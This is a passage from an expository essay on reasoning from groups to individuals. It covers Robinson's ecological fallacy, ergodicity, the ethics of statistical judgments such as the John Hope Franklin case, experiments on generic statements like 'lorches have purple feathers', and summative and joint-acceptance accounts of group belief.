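| South | 50 | 5 (10%) | 950 | 57 (6%) | 6.2% |

In both regions, foreign-born people are more likely to be illiterate than native-born people. The North has more foreign-born people but less illiteracy, because its native-born people are much more likely to be able to read than those in the other region. Something similar probably explains the census figures, since schooling was worse in the South and immigrants had mostly settled elsewhere.

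Robinson's equation makes the condition for a reversal exact. We can write it as

r_e = (r − c × r_w) / (η_X × η_Y), where c = √(1 − η_X²) × √(1 − η_Y²).

Here r_e is the correlation between the places' percentages, r is the correlation across all individuals, and r_w is the average correlation across individuals within each place. The two η terms measure how much each property varies from place to place. When r is positive, r_e is negative if c × r_w is greater than r. In the invented example, r is about 0.107 and c × r_w is about 0.126, so the correlation between the regions' percentages is negative.

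Robinson concluded that correlations between places can't substitute for correlations between individuals. He supported this partly with a general claim that properties are never more closely correlated within places than in the whole population. His second example contradicts that claim. Since c can't be more than 1, the equation gives a negative result there only if the correlation within places is higher than the overall one. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the claim, because the reversal alone shows that the substitution is unsafe.

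Drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between groups later became known as the ecological fallacy. According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, election researchers responded to Robinson's paper by largely giving up figures for areas, even though within a few years Goodman had worked out conditions for using them safely. A team at the Harvard School of Public Health later reanalysed Robinson's data. According to Harvard Medical School, the team accepts his calculations but thinks that scientists have read too much into them. Figures for places can be what we need when we want to know about places, such as whether a state's schools are failing.

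### Differences between people and changes within one person

A correlation across individuals may not describe what happens within any one of them. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because they have had more practice. But when one person types faster than usual, they tend to make more mistakes. It would therefore be bad advice to tell a slow typist to speed up in order to make fewer mistakes, even though the correlation across typists is real.

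That example comes from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) uses it to introduce a test of how common the problem is. Statistics about a group carry over to individuals over time if the process is ergodic, which requires that the same process operate in everyone and that its statistical properties stay constant. Few human traits meet these conditions. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone would smoke for 20% of their lives.

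Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six studies that had each measured the same people many times. In the first, 78 adults, 43 of them with depression or an anxiety disorder, rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Another study recorded heart activity in 69 people, and the other four tracked the moods of patients or volunteers, including 535 people in the Netherlands. We can picture each study as a grid with a column for each person and a row for each occasion. The researchers calculated correlations down each column, which show how one person's measurements vary together over time, and along each row, which show how measurements vary together across people at one time.

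The two methods gave similar averages for single measures such as worry or heart rate, with no significant difference for 14 of the 15 measures. Average correlations agreed in only four of nine comparisons. Across people, worry and depressed mood had an average correlation of 0.71. Within individuals, the correlation averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. So for some participants, days of more worry were almost always days of lower mood, while for others the two were hardly connected.

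Fisher and colleagues also stress that the correlations varied two to four times as much from person to person as they did from one occasion to another. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation across people on one occasion estimates a single figure for the group. Those estimates get closer together as more people take part, however different the people are, so with enough participants the ratio could be as large as we like. In *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia discuss how group estimates vary over time within a sample.

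The differences between individuals are more convincing. Each participant in the first study gave about 130 sets of ratings. If those ratings were independent, chance would make the estimates for worry and mood vary by only about 0.07 around an average of 0.40. They varied by 0.22, and by about as much after the researchers corrected for the influence of each rating on the next.

In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried object to the claim that group findings carry over to individuals only if a process is ergodic. It may be enough to account for how people differ, either by measuring the differences or by assigning people to treatments at random. If a drug works better than a placebo in a randomised trial, we can conclude that it helps the average patient, as long as its effect is stable over time. That is a good reason to prescribe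 it to someone we know nothing else about. But it doesn't show that the drug will help that patient, because some patients can get worse even if the drug helps on average.

Measuring everyone once doesn't solve the problem either. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, shows that the resulting correlation combines the between-person and within-person correlations. A single typing test of many people would mix the effect of practice with the effect of hurrying, and the result might describe neither.

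Reversals also occur in brain research. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a task in which more than 4,000 children pressed a button when they saw an arrow, but had to hold back if a stop signal followed. The researchers compared children with each other, then followed each child from one trial to the next. The link between brain activity and reaction time often changed direction between the two analyses. Some of the difference may come from the measurements, because the first analysis used the contrast in brain activity between successful stopping and ordinary responses, while the second used activity throughout the task. But a researcher who wants to know what a child's brain does when that child reacts slowly still needs the second kind of analysis.

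### Is it wrong to judge a person by accurate statistics?

Some philosophers think that relying on statistics, even accurate ones, can wrong a person as well as lead us to misjudge them. Their best-known example comes from the historian John Hope Franklin. The night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club, where he had been the first Black member. A woman there handed him her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat.

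Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, discusses Tamar Gendler's analysis of the case. Gendler thinks the woman's assumption may have been rational given her evidence, because nearly all the Black men in the club were attendants. On that view, her mistake was moral or practical. She shouldn't have acted on the assumption, or perhaps morally shouldn't have made it.

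But she may simply have used the wrong reference class. In Bolinger's description, the other Black men were attendants in uniform, and Franklin was wearing a suit. If there were 29 attendants, 29 of the 30 Black men in the club were staff, but the only one in a suit was not. We can repair the example by supposing that the attendants wore suits too. The probability that Franklin is an attendant is then about 0.97, but it still seems wrong to hand him the ticket.

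Two legal examples raise the same problem but don't involve race. In one, 500 people are at an event but only 25 paid to get in, and there are no tickets or receipts. Each person has a 95% chance of not having paid, but it seems unjust to fine one of them, Alfred, on that basis alone. In the other, a bus injures someone in a town where one company runs 90% of the buses, which doesn't seem enough to hold the company liable. If the company ran only half the buses, but a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was the company's, that would seem enough, even though the company would be less likely to be at fault than in the first case. Some philosophers, including Sarah Moss, therefore think the problem lies in the kind of evidence that statistics provide.

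Bolinger's own explanation is based on what she calls acceptance. To accept a claim is to stop considering that it might be false and to rely on it when deciding what to do. One test of whether we may accept a claim is whether being certain of it would change the best thing to do.

Suppose that bringing Maria bagels is worth 10 if she likes them and 0 if she doesn't, and that bringing fruit is worth 5 either way. If there is a 0.62 chance that she likes bagels, they are worth 6.2 on average, so they are the better choice. They would also be better if we were certain she liked them, so we pass the test. Now suppose that bringing bagels she doesn't like is worth −20, because there will be nothing else to eat all day. The bagels are then worth −1.4 on average, so fruit is better. But bagels would still be better if we were certain she liked them, so we fail the test and shouldn't take it for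 granted that she does.

The woman at the club fails this test. If she were certain that Franklin was an attendant, handing him the ticket would be best. Since she isn't, it would be better to ask whether he works there, which takes almost no effort and avoids a serious insult. Bolinger adds that each such mistake is worse because members of the same groups suffer them repeatedly. She also thinks that raising the required probability isn't enough, because we need evidence that lets us dismiss the possibility of error, and even a very high percentage often doesn't let us do so.

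Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief itself can wrong someone, even if the believer never acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes Spencer, a waiter who has read studies finding that Black diners tip less on average than white diners. He believes that a Black diner he is serving will tip badly, and says he is only following the evidence. Basu later argues in *Radical moral encroachment* (2019) that the higher the moral stakes of a belief, the more evidence we need to justify it. On this view, statistics as strong as Spencer's might justify a belief about the weather but not his belief about the diner.

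Spencer's evidence is weaker than he thinks. A difference between two averages doesn't show that a particular Black diner will tip badly, or tip less than a particular white diner, just as a comparison between New Yorkers and outsiders is little help in comparing one New Yorker with one outsider. The difference in average tips supports, at most, a slightly lower estimate of what that Black diner will tip.

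The best reply to Basu extends this point to cases with much stronger statistics. Before the draw, we don't usually believe outright that a lottery ticket will lose, even if its chance of winning is one in a million. We think only that it will almost certainly lose, and nothing moral is at stake. Similarly, the woman's evidence justified thinking that Franklin was probably an attendant, but not believing outright that he was. If so, her belief was unjustified by ordinary standards of evidence, and we don't need moral standards for belief to explain what was wrong with it.

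This reply raises a problem, because we believe plenty of things outright that are less certain than a lottery loss, such as that the grocery shop will be open on the way home. Bolinger can explain why such beliefs are acceptable, since being wrong about the shop would matter little. Someone who gives the lottery reply has to explain this by the kind of evidence involved, as Moss does.

The reply also leaves open whether an accurate estimate of probability can wrong someone. Basu assumes that Spencer wrongs the diner and asks what the wrong is, so her example can't persuade anyone who rejects that assumption. If Spencer believed only that the diner was slightly more likely than average to leave a small tip, and served every table equally well, it would be hard to say what the diner could fairly demand that he change.

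## What do people come to believe about members when they hear such claims?

The figures support only a cautious guess that Maria likes bagels, but someone who hears "New Yorkers like bagels" may be much more confident that she does. With a real group, it is hard to tell how much of that confidence comes from the sentence and how much from what the listener already believed. Psychologists therefore often use invented kinds, which nobody has opinions about yet.

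### Purple feathers on a remote island

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) tested both claims in the title of their paper, *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*. As Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, participants learned about animals on a remote island, with names such as "lorches" and "morseths". Some read "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers, and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true.

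People who read the generic estimated that about 95% of the animals had the feature. People who read the percentages often accepted the generic at much lower levels, sometimes at 10%. Published summaries put the average accepted level at 65% or 70%. For "most lorches have purple feathers", the inferred and accepted percentages were both just under 80%. The gap between inferred and accepted percentages also doesn't appear for accidental or temporary features, such as muddy feathers or broken legs.

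If people talk the way these participants answered, a generic can make a trait seem more common than it is without anyone lying. A speaker who knows that 30% of lorches have purple feathers says "lorches have purple feathers", and the listener concludes that nearly all of them do.

The averages are easy to misread, though, because each participant's score was the mean of all the percentages at which they answered "true".

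| Lowest percentage accepted | All percentages accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60% |
| 50% | 50, 70, 90 | 70% |
| 70% | 70, 90 | 80% |
| 90% | 90 | 90% |

Someone who accepts the generic even at 10% scores 50%. People who accept it from 30% or 50% upwards would average about 65% or 70%, so an average in that range doesn't mean that people want two thirds of lorches to have purple feathers before they agree. The scoring therefore makes the gap for generics look smaller than it is.

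### Is the gap peculiar to generics?

The same scoring can hide a gap completely. "Most lorches have purple feathers" is true when more than half of them do, yet someone who applies that rule without error scores 80%. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal point out in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that this is close to the 78% people inferred from "most", so the two figures nearly match only because the scoring inflates the first.

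They ran the comparison again with a more direct question. One group of participants gave the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and another group gave the percentage they would infer if it were true. In the first experiment, with 114 people, the inferred figure was about 10 points higher than the minimum for sentences with "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". The difference for generics was smaller and not statistically significant. In the second, which had 104 people and used dangerous features such as "deadly red feathers", there was a gap for every type of sentence, including generics.

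Participants also set a higher minimum for generics than for "most", which seems to contradict the idea that generics need little evidence. Being asked to name a minimum may make people think of a strict standard, even if they would still answer "true" when told that 30% of lorches have purple feathers. Speakers judge a particular case when they decide whether to say something, so the true-or-false answers are probably the better guide to when people use generics. But those answers don't show that generics are unique, because the comparison with "most" was flawed.

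Some gap is also unavoidable. "More than half of lorches have purple feathers" is true at 51%, but it is also true at every higher percentage, and a listener who estimated 51% would be ignoring those possibilities. We still need to explain why listeners infer a figure as high as 95% from a generic.

Cella and colleagues describe Tessler and Goodman's explanation, in which a listener who hears a generic learns that the feature's prevalence is above some threshold, but not what the threshold is. The listener therefore relies on what they know about features of that sort. In a simple version, every threshold is equally likely, so we multiply the listener's initial probability for each prevalence by that prevalence, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The initial probabilities below are invented.

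| Feature | Possible prevalence | Probability before the generic | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple feathers | 0% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Purple feathers | 50% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Purple feathers | 100% | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| A rare disease | 0% | 0.90 | 0 |
| A rare disease | 1% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| A rare disease | 20% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

After hearing the generic, this listener expects about 95% of lorches to have purple feathers, because a species usually either has a colour or lacks it. For the disease, the listener expects only about 14% to have it. The model also explains why someone would say "mosquitoes carry malaria" when very few do. The sentence leaves the listener better informed, because if the true figure is 1%, hearing it raises the probability the listener gives that figure from 0.09 to 0.31.

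Participants in these experiments take the sentence as given, but listeners in ordinary life can doubt it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) examined how people, including experts, read scientific conclusions. Participants thought that generic conclusions applied more widely than conclusions in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might", but they found the past-tense versions more credible than the generic ones. Fewer readers may therefore believe a generic conclusion, even if they understand it as a broader claim.

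### Generics about people

Cella and colleagues ran four experiments with 665 American adults to test whether people treat generics about human groups more cautiously because they know that people vary.

The first study repeated the animal experiment with 112 people and found a very large gap of 1.98 standard deviations between the inferred and accepted percentages. The second, with 213 people, compared invented animals with invented peoples. The researchers described the island as roughly the size of Alaska, with a varied climate and landscape, so that participants wouldn't picture a stereotypical small tropical island. The features included sleeping under trees and having large tonsils. The participants' task (inferring a percentage or judging the sentence) accounted for 40% of the variation in scores that other factors didn't explain. Whether the sentences were about animals or people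 made no significant difference.

In a separate test without generics, 74 people read that three members of an invented kind had some feature and estimated how many others would share it. Their estimates were 0.58 standard deviations lower for people than for animals. So they expected human groups to be more varied, but that expectation seems to have had little effect when people read a generic. This fits poorly with Tessler and Goodman's model, which predicts that lower initial expectations lead to lower estimates after the generic.

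The result is less secure than the size of the effect suggests. Recruitment slowed partway through the third experiment, and Cella and colleagues began admitting Amazon Mechanical Turk workers without the platform's "Master" qualification. They report in their supplement that these 101 people showed no significant overall gap. After seeing that their answers differed, the researchers replaced them with Masters, and the final sample of 229 did show a gap. Careless answers could have obscured a gap among the 101. The gap may also be smaller among people with less practice at such tasks.

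The third experiment also looked at danger. Several theorists expect people to accept generics about dangerous features on little evidence. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) explains that failing to avoid a harmful animal is worse than needlessly avoiding a harmless one. Cimpian and colleagues had found such an effect, but many of their dangerous features were also distinctive, such as scales with a deadly venom that no other animal had. Cella and colleagues used shorter sentences like "Xs carry a deadly virus" and found that danger made no difference to how readily people accepted the generic. A fourth experiment, with 111 people and items closer to the original ones, also found no difference. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found that danger does matter, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated how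 much.

Whether a feature was dangerous made more difference to what people inferred. They estimated that about 92% of a kind had a neutral feature and about 85% had a dangerous one. Tessler and Goodman's model would predict this if people expect dangerous features to be rare. Even so, someone who hears that an unfamiliar people "hunt strangers" may conclude that most of them do.

Young children draw similar conclusions. In *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) showed children pictures of six invented animals, of which none, two, four or all had some feature, and asked whether a puppet was right to say, for example, "crullets have spots". Like adults, four- and five-year-olds accepted generics at a wide range of prevalence levels, and in a second experiment they took a generic to mean that nearly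 every member had the feature. Even children aged 7 to 11 didn't understand "most" as adults do.

Generics may also affect why children think a group's members are alike. According to Rhodes (2025), children take generics about social groups as a sign of objective, natural differences between people, sometimes regardless of what the sentence says. On this view, a child could hear something harmless about a group and still come to think of its members as a different kind of person. Here too, other researchers doubt that generics have a special effect. Reuter and colleagues cite work by Hoicka and others in which generics didn't encourage such beliefs any more than sentences with words like "some" or "most" did.

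### Hearing "all" as a generic

Adding a quantifier doesn't always prevent the confusion. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked 56 people to answer yes or no to sentences with "all", "some" or neither.

| Sentence type | Example | Accepted as a generic | Accepted with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the kind's nature, nearly every member | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
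| Part of the kind's nature, one sex only | Lions have manes | 85% | 51% |
| Common but not part of its nature | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Rare and dangerous | Pit bulls maul children | 77% | 14% |

All four kinds of sentence are false when they begin with "all", but people accepted "all lions have manes" and others like it about half the time. *Do ducks lay eggs?*, by Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which 28 students accepted sentences about characteristic features 46% of the time and the rest 7% of the time.

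People may have taken "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, or all female ducks. To discourage those readings, Leslie and colleagues gave 27 other participants a population figure before each sentence, for example that there are 431 million ducks in the world. Acceptance of the one-sex sentences fell to 30%. In another experiment, 16 people put the sentences into their own words. Only 1% of their versions mentioned types, and 1.6% mentioned a subset such as females. They turned sentences with "all" into generics 36% of the time.

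Ignorance was not the main cause either. When 40 people also judged sentences such as "male ducks lay eggs", most of them knew the facts. People who judged the "all" sentences first accepted those about traits found in only one sex 50% of the time. People who first answered the questions about males and females accepted them 32% of the time. On 19% of occasions, people in this second group accepted a sentence like "all ducks lay eggs" after rejecting one like "male ducks lay eggs".

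Leslie and colleagues think that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, so people fall back on the generic when they don't make the effort to consider "all". The reminders helped, which fits this explanation. But the error appeared only with features that people regard as part of a kind's nature. "All New Yorkers like bagels" is more like "all cars have radios", so most people would probably reject it. The risk is greater for traits that people think belong to a group's nature, although the one-sex sentences in these experiments were all about animals.

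### Are stereotypes accurate?

Listeners who know something about a group don't necessarily infer that 95% of its members have the feature. Khemlani and colleagues also asked their students what percentage of each kind had the feature. For the rare and dangerous features, the students accepted 68% of the generics but estimated an average prevalence of 36%. For the characteristic ones, they accepted 89% and estimated 70%. So a person can agree with a generic while believing that it fits far fewer than 95% of members.

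This matters to a dispute about stereotypes. The social psychologist Lee Jussim argues that many are fairly accurate. The evidence comes largely from studies that ask people what percentage of a group has some characteristic, or how much two groups differ, and compare the answers with censuses or surveys. Many of the estimates follow the real differences closely. Jussim accepts some exceptions, including beliefs about national character, which fit poorly with how people in different countries describe their own personalities.

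Estimates can be accurate in two ways, by correlating with the true figures and by being close to them. Suppose that 62%, 48% and 30% of the people in three cities like bagels, and someone estimates 92%, 78% and 60%. The estimates correlate perfectly with the truth, because they get every difference between the cities right, but each is 30 points too high. We need both measures to judge someone's estimates.

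In a 2017 reply to Jussim, Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian argued that people mostly hold stereotypes as generic beliefs, which depend only loosely on statistics, rather than as estimates. Someone can know that most boys cry and still agree that "boys don't cry". If the stereotype is the generic belief, asking people for a percentage measures something else, and an accurate answer doesn't make the stereotype accurate.

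The critics are right that accurate estimates can't vindicate a generic belief, but they still need to say what would make the generic false. On Cohen's relative condition, a difference of 62% to 48% is enough to make "New Yorkers like bagels" true, so someone who believes it on those grounds has made no mistake. Critics can answer that the harm lies in what people infer from the belief. Their evidence for this comes mainly from experiments with lorches and invented peoples, in which participants had no information except the sentence. People who know the group, or have met the person they are judging, have other information to use.

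A better test would be to ask the same people for their estimate and whether they accept the generic, then have them make predictions about individual members. If two people both estimate 62%, but the one who accepts "New Yorkers like bagels" is much more confident that Maria likes them, the generic belief is probably contributing to that prediction. If their predictions are the same, Jussim's estimates are a better measure of the beliefs people use.

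### From a group's decision to its members' opinions

People also draw conclusions about members from what an organised group decides. Suppose the thousand New Yorkers vote on whether the city should pay for free bagels, and 620 vote yes. The city adopts the plan if the rule requires a simple majority, but rejects it if the rule requires two thirds. The voters want the same thing in both cases, but someone who hears only the result may think New Yorkers favour the plan in the first case and oppose it in the second.

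Scott Allison and David Messick named this mistake the group attribution error in 1985. In their experiments, people who read about a group's decision paid too little attention to how the group had reached it, and tended to assume that the members agreed with it.

We can learn something about the members from a group's decision, but how much depends on the rule the group used to make it. Suppose a board of five decides by majority vote, and each member was equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. If the board approves a merger, there is a 69% chance that any given member voted for it. If the chair decides alone, we learn nothing about the other four from the approval.

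People can make this error after learning of a vote or an official decision, even without hearing a generic statement about the members. A sentence like "The board wants a merger" may make the error more likely because it leaves out the decision rule.

### More mind for the group, less for its members

People also seem to attribute less of a mind to a group's members when they attribute more of one to the group itself. In one experiment, 24 people rated 20 groups, including the McDonald's corporation, the US Marine Corps and Facebook users, on how far the group had a mind of its own and how far its average member did. Having a mind meant being able to plan, intend and think for oneself. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.60, and a repeat with 18 people and 20 other groups gave −0.71.

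These correlations compare average ratings across groups, so they have the same weakness Robinson found in state-level figures. They don't show that an individual who attributes more mind to a group attributes less to its members.

A third experiment is better evidence, because the researchers varied how close-knit the groups were. They described student clubs to 62 people. In one version, everyone in the drama club came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, was in the final year and lived in the same house. In another, the members came from all over the world and lived in different parts of the city. Each person rated some close-knit clubs and some loose ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

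| Rating | Close-knit clubs | Loose clubs |
|---|---|---|
| The club has a mind | 4.48 | 3.15 |
| Its average member has a mind | 5.43 | 6.05 |
| The club is responsible for what it does | 5.16 | 3.89 |
| Its average member is responsible for what the club does | 4.49 | 3.38 |

The first two differences are about 0.74 and 0.45 standard deviations of the differences between each participant's ratings, with the smaller effect on members. Participants still attributed more mind to members of close-knit clubs than to the clubs themselves. A fourth experiment found the same pattern with 25 people who watched videos in which fish of one size swam in a coordinated way and fish of different sizes didn't.

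Participants may have given the members lower scores because they thought these members were more likely to agree with each other, not because they thought the members had less capacity to think. In everyday English, people with "a mind of their own" are independent-minded, and it is reasonable to expect less independence from people who live together and have similar backgrounds.

In the experiments, participants held members of close-knit clubs more responsible for what the club did, even though they thought those members had less of a mind of their own. This suggests that seeing a group as a unit affects whom people blame. But the experiments varied how close-knit a group was, not the wording of claims about it, so they don't show that saying "the company wants a merger" makes people think its employees have less of a mind of their own.

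## Does a group believe whatever most of its members believe?

Someone who hears that a board wants a merger may assume that most of its members want one. On the simplest account of group attitudes, that assumption is correct. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that groups believe and want things only in a metaphorical sense, and that statements about a group's beliefs are indirect statements about its members. If someone says that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-trade-union laws, they mean that all or most industrial workers are. Philosophers call this the summative account:

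A group believes that p if and only if all or most of its members believe that p.

Quinton didn't think every statement about a group works this way. "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged" can't be about each aristocrat, because nobody can be hierarchically arranged alone. But individuals can have beliefs, so the account can explain group belief without supposing that groups have experiences of their own. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman reject the account but see this as part of its appeal.

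### Which members count, and how many?

To apply the account, we need to know whose beliefs to count. We have seen that "Russia" can mean Russians in general in one sentence and a few diplomats in another. Similarly, only some members of an organisation may have a say in what it believes. Philosophers call them the operative members. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer 2022) gives the example of Apple shop workers, who belong to Apple but don't decide what the company believes. Quinton partly allowed for such differences between members, since his definition of a summative statement also covers statements about a group's most influential people.

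Operative members may not all count equally. Broncano-Berrocal imagines a group with ten of them, whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one point. If the two experts believe a claim and the other eight think it is false, the claim wins by ten points to eight. Most of the operative members then reject the group's official view. Broncano-Berrocal therefore suggests a weighted version of the account, on which a group believes something if enough members with enough weight believe it.

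It is also unclear what share of the members is enough. Pettigrew supposes that in 1916, 62,820,011 Russians believed that Rasputin was evil and 62,820,010 believed that he was good. Despite this majority, it would be a stretch to say that Russia believed he was evil. But after 52% of voters chose to leave the European Union, many people might have accepted the headline "Brits believe the UK should leave".

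Lowering the threshold further, so that half the members can meet it, causes a different problem, because the group can then hold contradictory beliefs. Faria, in *Group Belief* (2021), considers the view that a group believes whatever some of its members believe. On this view, if half of a Vatican council thinks that women can be priests and half thinks that they can't, the council would believe both.

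Pettigrew thinks the right threshold depends partly on what the listener will do with the information. Suppose 70% of the people who work on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change believe that temperatures won't rise by more than 3°C. We might tell a curious friend that the panel believes this, but we should be more careful about saying so to a policymaker who is about to rely on it.

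The views of the other members may matter too. Pettigrew would be inclined to say that Russia believed Rasputin was evil if 70% of Russians believed it and the rest were undecided, but that Russia didn't believe it if the other 30% thought he was good. One explanation is that we subtract the share of disbelievers from the share of believers and ask whether the result is high enough.

| Believe it | Disbelieve it | Undecided | Believers minus disbelievers |
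|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 70 points |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 40 points |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 40 points |

This is the same calculation that gave the thousand New Yorkers an average of 0.47 for bagels. It separates the first two rows, as Pettigrew wants. But it treats the last two as equal, although most people in the last group don't hold the belief at all. A better rule might require both a majority and a wide margin.

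### When nobody knows that everyone agrees

Even if every member believes something, they may not know that they agree. The belief is then shared, but it isn't a common attitude.

A common attitude also requires beliefs about what the others believe, and these matter when people will act only if others do. List uses a well-known example from computer science. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

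Suppose the first general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. The second general now knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the message got through, so the second sends a confirmation. If that arrives too, the first general knows that the second knows the plan, but the second doesn't know that the confirmation got through. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the next level is still missing. However many messages arrive, the generals never have a common belief that they will attack, so they stay where they are.

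Most people coordinate because they don't insist on certainty and often learn things together. At a public inauguration, everyone sees who has taken office and sees that everyone else has seen it. List also describes research by Mackie on the campaign against footbinding in China. Parents formed associations and publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A parent who privately disliked the practice would still have worried about finding a husband for a daughter with unbound feet. The pledges gave that parent a reason to believe that some families would accept her.

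People can also be wrong about what others think. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people behave alike in public while each thinks their private attitude differs from everyone else's. List cites Prentice and Miller, who found that university students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they themselves were. He also cites O'Gorman's study of a survey suggesting that, in 1968, most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

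Some students do enjoy heavy drinking, and some white Americans did support segregation. But both findings show why a count of private opinions can be a poor guide to what a group will do. If most students at a party dislike heavy drinking but think the others enjoy it, they may all keep drinking. The summative account still accurately describes what the students privately think.

List expects such a situation to be fragile. If a few students openly admit that they don't enjoy it, the others may discover that they aren't alone. A real common attitude should be more likely to survive such admissions.

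Should we say that a group believes something only if its members know that they agree? Margaret Gilbert imagines an anthropologist who writes that the Zuni, a Native American people, believe that the north is the region of force and destruction. The anthropologist's evidence is that each of them believes it but keeps quiet for fear that the others would laugh. Their silence seems to cast doubt on the claim that the Zuni believe it.

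Broncano-Berrocal replies with a similar case that supports the opposite conclusion. All the members of a company's board find the chief executive obnoxious, but they act as if they like him because they want to be promoted. Each thinks the others really like him. If a shareholder sends them a questionnaire and reads their answers, it seems acceptable for the shareholder to conclude that the board thinks the chief executive is obnoxious.

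The difference probably comes from what we want to know. The anthropologist's statement sounds like a description of a tradition, and a belief that nobody mentions is hardly a tradition. The shareholder wants to know what the directors think of their boss, so it doesn't matter whether they have told each other.

### Can a group believe something that none of its members believe?

The summative account also has to deal with examples in which a group seems to believe something that its members don't. In a simple one from Gilbert and Pilchman, Joe meets Karen and says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen politely agrees. They then run into Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her answer seems right whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather.

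Other examples are meant to show that a group can lack a belief that all its members hold. Suppose a university's Food Committee and its Library Committee have exactly the same members, all of whom think the staff drink too much coffee. Gilbert thinks that the Food Committee can believe this while the Library Committee has no view, because coffee has nothing to do with libraries. Summativists can reply that a committee's official business limits what it should announce, not what it can believe.

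Pettigrew's example of a jury is harder for them. Every juror has seen evidence that proves the defendant's guilt, but the judge has ruled it inadmissible. Without it, they would all think he was innocent. As instructed, they leave the evidence out of their discussion and find him not guilty. Pettigrew thinks we can truly say that the jury believes the defendant is innocent, even though every juror believes he is guilty.

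The example depends on treating a verdict as a belief. In many legal systems, "not guilty" means only that the prosecution hasn't proved its case. A defender of the summative account can say that the jury acquitted a man all its members believed was guilty, which describes everything that happened without giving the jury a belief of its own.

The hiring committee example raises the same question, but involves no judge. Three members rank four candidates, with 1 as the best position. The bottom row shows the sum of each candidate's positions, so a lower total is better. This total is a version of the Borda score, a standard way to combine rankings.

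| Ranking by | Agnes | Bethany | Caleb | Dragan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

After discussing the rankings, the committee agrees to present Caleb as the best candidate, because he is the only one nobody ranked last. Pettigrew thinks it is then true that the committee believes Caleb is best.

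No ordinary way of counting the members' opinions would produce the belief that Caleb is best. Two of the three members think Agnes is best, so on the summative account the committee believes that Agnes is best. Agnes also has the lowest total when the members' rankings are added up, and Caleb has the highest. In head-to-head comparisons, Caleb loses to Agnes, Bethany and Dragan by two votes to one each time. If the committee believes that Caleb is best, it must be because of what the members agreed to do after they had formed their own opinions.

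### Gilbert's joint acceptance account

Gilbert first proposed an account of this kind in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). On this account, a group believes that p if and only if its members have openly expressed their willingness to accept p together, and this is common knowledge among them. Accepting a claim here means adopting a policy of treating it as true when deciding what to do or say. People can accept a claim without believing it, as when a lawyer argues that a client is innocent but thinks the client is guilty.

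Gilbert later put the account in terms of joint commitment. If Jake decides to go to the shop, he commits himself to going, but he can cancel that commitment by changing his mind. Members who are jointly committed to a belief can't cancel the commitment alone. They have to act, as far as possible, like mouthpieces of a single believer. If one of them tells the university's president that Caleb was a poor choice, the others are in a position to rebuke that person.

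This explains the examples well. The hiring committee believes that Caleb is best because its members agreed to treat him as the best. Karen can speak for Joe because they openly agreed about the weather. The Food Committee has adopted a view about coffee and the Library Committee hasn't. The secretive Zuni don't have a group belief either, because none of them has expressed willingness to accept the claim about the north.

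Gilbert's account works less well for people who have never agreed to anything. We can say that the passengers on a train believe it is going to London even if they haven't spoken to each other, and that a market expects a company to lose value. Pettigrew thinks Gilbert has mistaken a procedure that some groups follow for a feature of all group belief. Suppose the hiring committee's official rules forbid discussion and require it to choose the candidate with the lowest total, who is Agnes. If the members meet anyway and agree on Caleb, the committee believes in one sense that Caleb is best and in another that Agnes is.

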